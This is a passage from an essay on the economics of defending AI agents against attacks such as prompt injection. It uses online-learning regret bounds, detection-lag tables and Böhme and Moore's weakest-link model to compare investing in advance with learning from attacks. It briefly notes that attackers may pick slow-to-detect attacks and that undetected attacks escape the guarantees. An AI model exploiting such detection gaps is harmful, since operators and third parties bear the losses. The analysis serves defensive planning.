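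#### Collecting enough attacks

At one attack a day, 23,500 rounds would take about 64 years. Few individual operators would wait that long for a guarantee, though they might learn useful lessons from far fewer attacks. A supplier that collects reports from many customers could learn faster. If its agents faced a total of 1,000 attacks a day, it would reach 23,500 rounds in about 24 days. Failed attacks count as rounds, and Barth and colleagues show that their results also cover several uncoordinated attackers. However, the customers' systems would need to be similar enough for a lesson from one to apply to the others.

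### What detection lag does to the guarantee

The learner in Barth and colleagues' model finds out about each attack before the next one begins. Computer scientists have studied what happens when this information arrives late, but not in this model, so applying their results here is an inference.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a simple way to handle a fixed delay, extending earlier work by Weinberger and Ordentlich. If information about an attack arrives two rounds late, the defender can run three copies of the learner in turn. The first copy handles attacks 1, 4 and 7, the second 2, 5 and 8, and the third 3, 6 and 9. By attack 4, the first copy knows what happened in attack 1, so it never has to act with information missing. But each copy sees only a third of the attacks, so the defender needs three times as many attacks to learn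 as much as it would without the delay.

For a delay of τ rounds, this gives

sufficient rounds with the delay = (τ + 1) × sufficient rounds without it

With a delay of two rounds, the 23,500 in the example becomes about 70,600. The delay counts the later attacks that begin before the defender learns about an earlier one, so the same number of days can matter a little or a lot. The table applies the formula to the supplier whose agents face 1,000 attacks a day:

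| Detection lag | Delay in rounds | Sufficient rounds for a 10% gap | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23,500 | 24 days |
| 1 hour | 42 | 1 million | 2.8 years |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 23.6 million | 65 years |
| 14 days | 14,000 | 330 million | 900 years |

With a detection lag of one day, the supplier takes about as long to reach the guarantee as a single operator who faces one attack a day and detects it at once. Most of the supplier's extra attacks arrive before it has learned from the earlier ones, so collecting more reports does little to shorten that time unless detection also becomes faster.

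Real learners may do much better than these figures, because the guarantee has to hold against the worst possible attacker. The learner here has full information, because it can work out what every division of the budget would have cost the attacker, and in that setting no method can generally avoid the penalty for delay. An attacker can repeat one attack until the defender finds out about it and then switch to another. Joulani and colleagues find that delay does much less harm if events follow a stable random pattern, because it then adds a roughly fixed amount to the learner's total loss instead of multiplying it. Slow detection may therefore be tolerable against criminals who keep reusing the same tricks, but far more harmful against an attacker who watches how the defender responds.

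Joulani and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that the delays do not depend on the learner's choices, whereas an attacker who sees the defences may deliberately choose an attack that is slow to detect. A 2015 result by Quanrud and Khashabi is useful here because it allows delays of any length. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) gives its bound on the learner's regret, which is its total loss compared with the best fixed choice. The regret grows no faster than

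√((D + T) × ln(K))

where T is the number of rounds, K is the number of options, and D is the sum of all the delays. Suppose a defender detects 9,900 out of 10,000 attacks at once and the other 100 after 1,000 rounds each. D is then 100,000, and the bound is about 3.3 times what it would be without delays. If every attack took 1,000 rounds to detect, it would be about 32 times as large. A few slow detections therefore do limited damage to the guarantee, but attacks that nobody ever detects have no finite delay, and no such bound covers them.

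### When it is rational to wait

A defender who learns from attacks can also save money by not defending against everything at the start. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who faces 25 possible attacks and can buy a separate defence against each. The defender knows what the defences cost but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack, and the attacker moves to the next cheapest.

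Payment cards followed this pattern in the UK. When banks began to require a PIN in shops, fraud there fell as they expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without the physical card much faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then issued card readers that checked the PIN for online payments too.

Böhme and Moore compare a planner who can buy defences only once with a learner who can buy more after each attack. In their example, the asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack costs $25,000.

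| Uncertainty about the cost of attacks | Planner's defences | Rounds with an attack | Learner's initial defences | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, a defender who learns from attacks (the learner) and one who invests in advance (the planner) buy the same defences, because there is nothing to learn. With a little uncertainty, the learner starts with fewer defences and suffers more attacks than the planner, but wastes less money. The return on security spending is 52.8% for the learner and 31.2% for the planner. A few successful attacks can therefore result from a sensible strategy.

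At higher levels of uncertainty, the planner buys no defences, because none is likely enough to block the right attack. The learner still buys seven in advance at level 4, since it can fill the gaps later. The chance to learn can therefore increase investment in advance as well as reduce it.

The result depends on the size of the losses. Each attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value, so the defender can survive several while learning. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses. A company whose agents leak other people's data may lose little by waiting, even if those people are badly harmed. In the OpenAI incident, too, much of the harm fell on another company, Hugging Face. Böhme and Moore accept that public policy may have to correct for such harm to others.

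When Böhme and Moore add defences with a large initial cost to the model, the learner invests more in advance at moderate levels of uncertainty. An agent's basic architecture may be such a defence, because adding source tags to tools is expensive once an operator has connected hundreds of them. Postponing a decision about which phrases a filter should flag costs much less.

An operator can also spend money to reduce uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to secure engineering before release, which tells the defender more about the system's flaws and raises the attacker's costs. A red-team exercise could do the same for an agent. In Böhme and Moore's example, cutting the learner's uncertainty from level 4 to level 1 reduces the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7% to 6.1%. Testing in advance is therefore useful even to an operator who plans to learn mostly from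 real attacks.

### Conditions that favour each approach

The arguments and models point to a fairly specific set of conditions:

| | Invest in advance when | Learn from attacks when |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single attack | The operator could not recover from it | The operator can absorb it |
| Detection | Attacks go unnoticed, or many more happen before anyone notices the first | The operator usually detects each attack before the next |
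| Number of attacks | They are rare | They are frequent, or operators share reports of them |
| Attacker's aims | The operator can predict what attackers want | The operator would have to guess |
| Attacker's behaviour | Attackers change methods to exploit the lag | Attackers reuse the same methods |
| Changing the defence later | It would mean rebuilding the agent | It takes a new rule or a change of staff |
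| Who suffers the harm | Mostly other people | Mostly the operator |

A single agent can meet conditions from both columns. For the invoice-paying agent, a fraudulent transfer to a new account may be impossible to recover, and the company already knows that thieves want money, so it makes sense to build in a payment cap and a delay for new accounts before the agent handles its first invoice. The company knows much less about which suppliers criminals will impersonate or how they will word their emails, and these details will keep changing. It could reasonably leave part of its budget for checking suppliers unassigned until it sees some attempts, since the cap and the delay limit the loss from each one.
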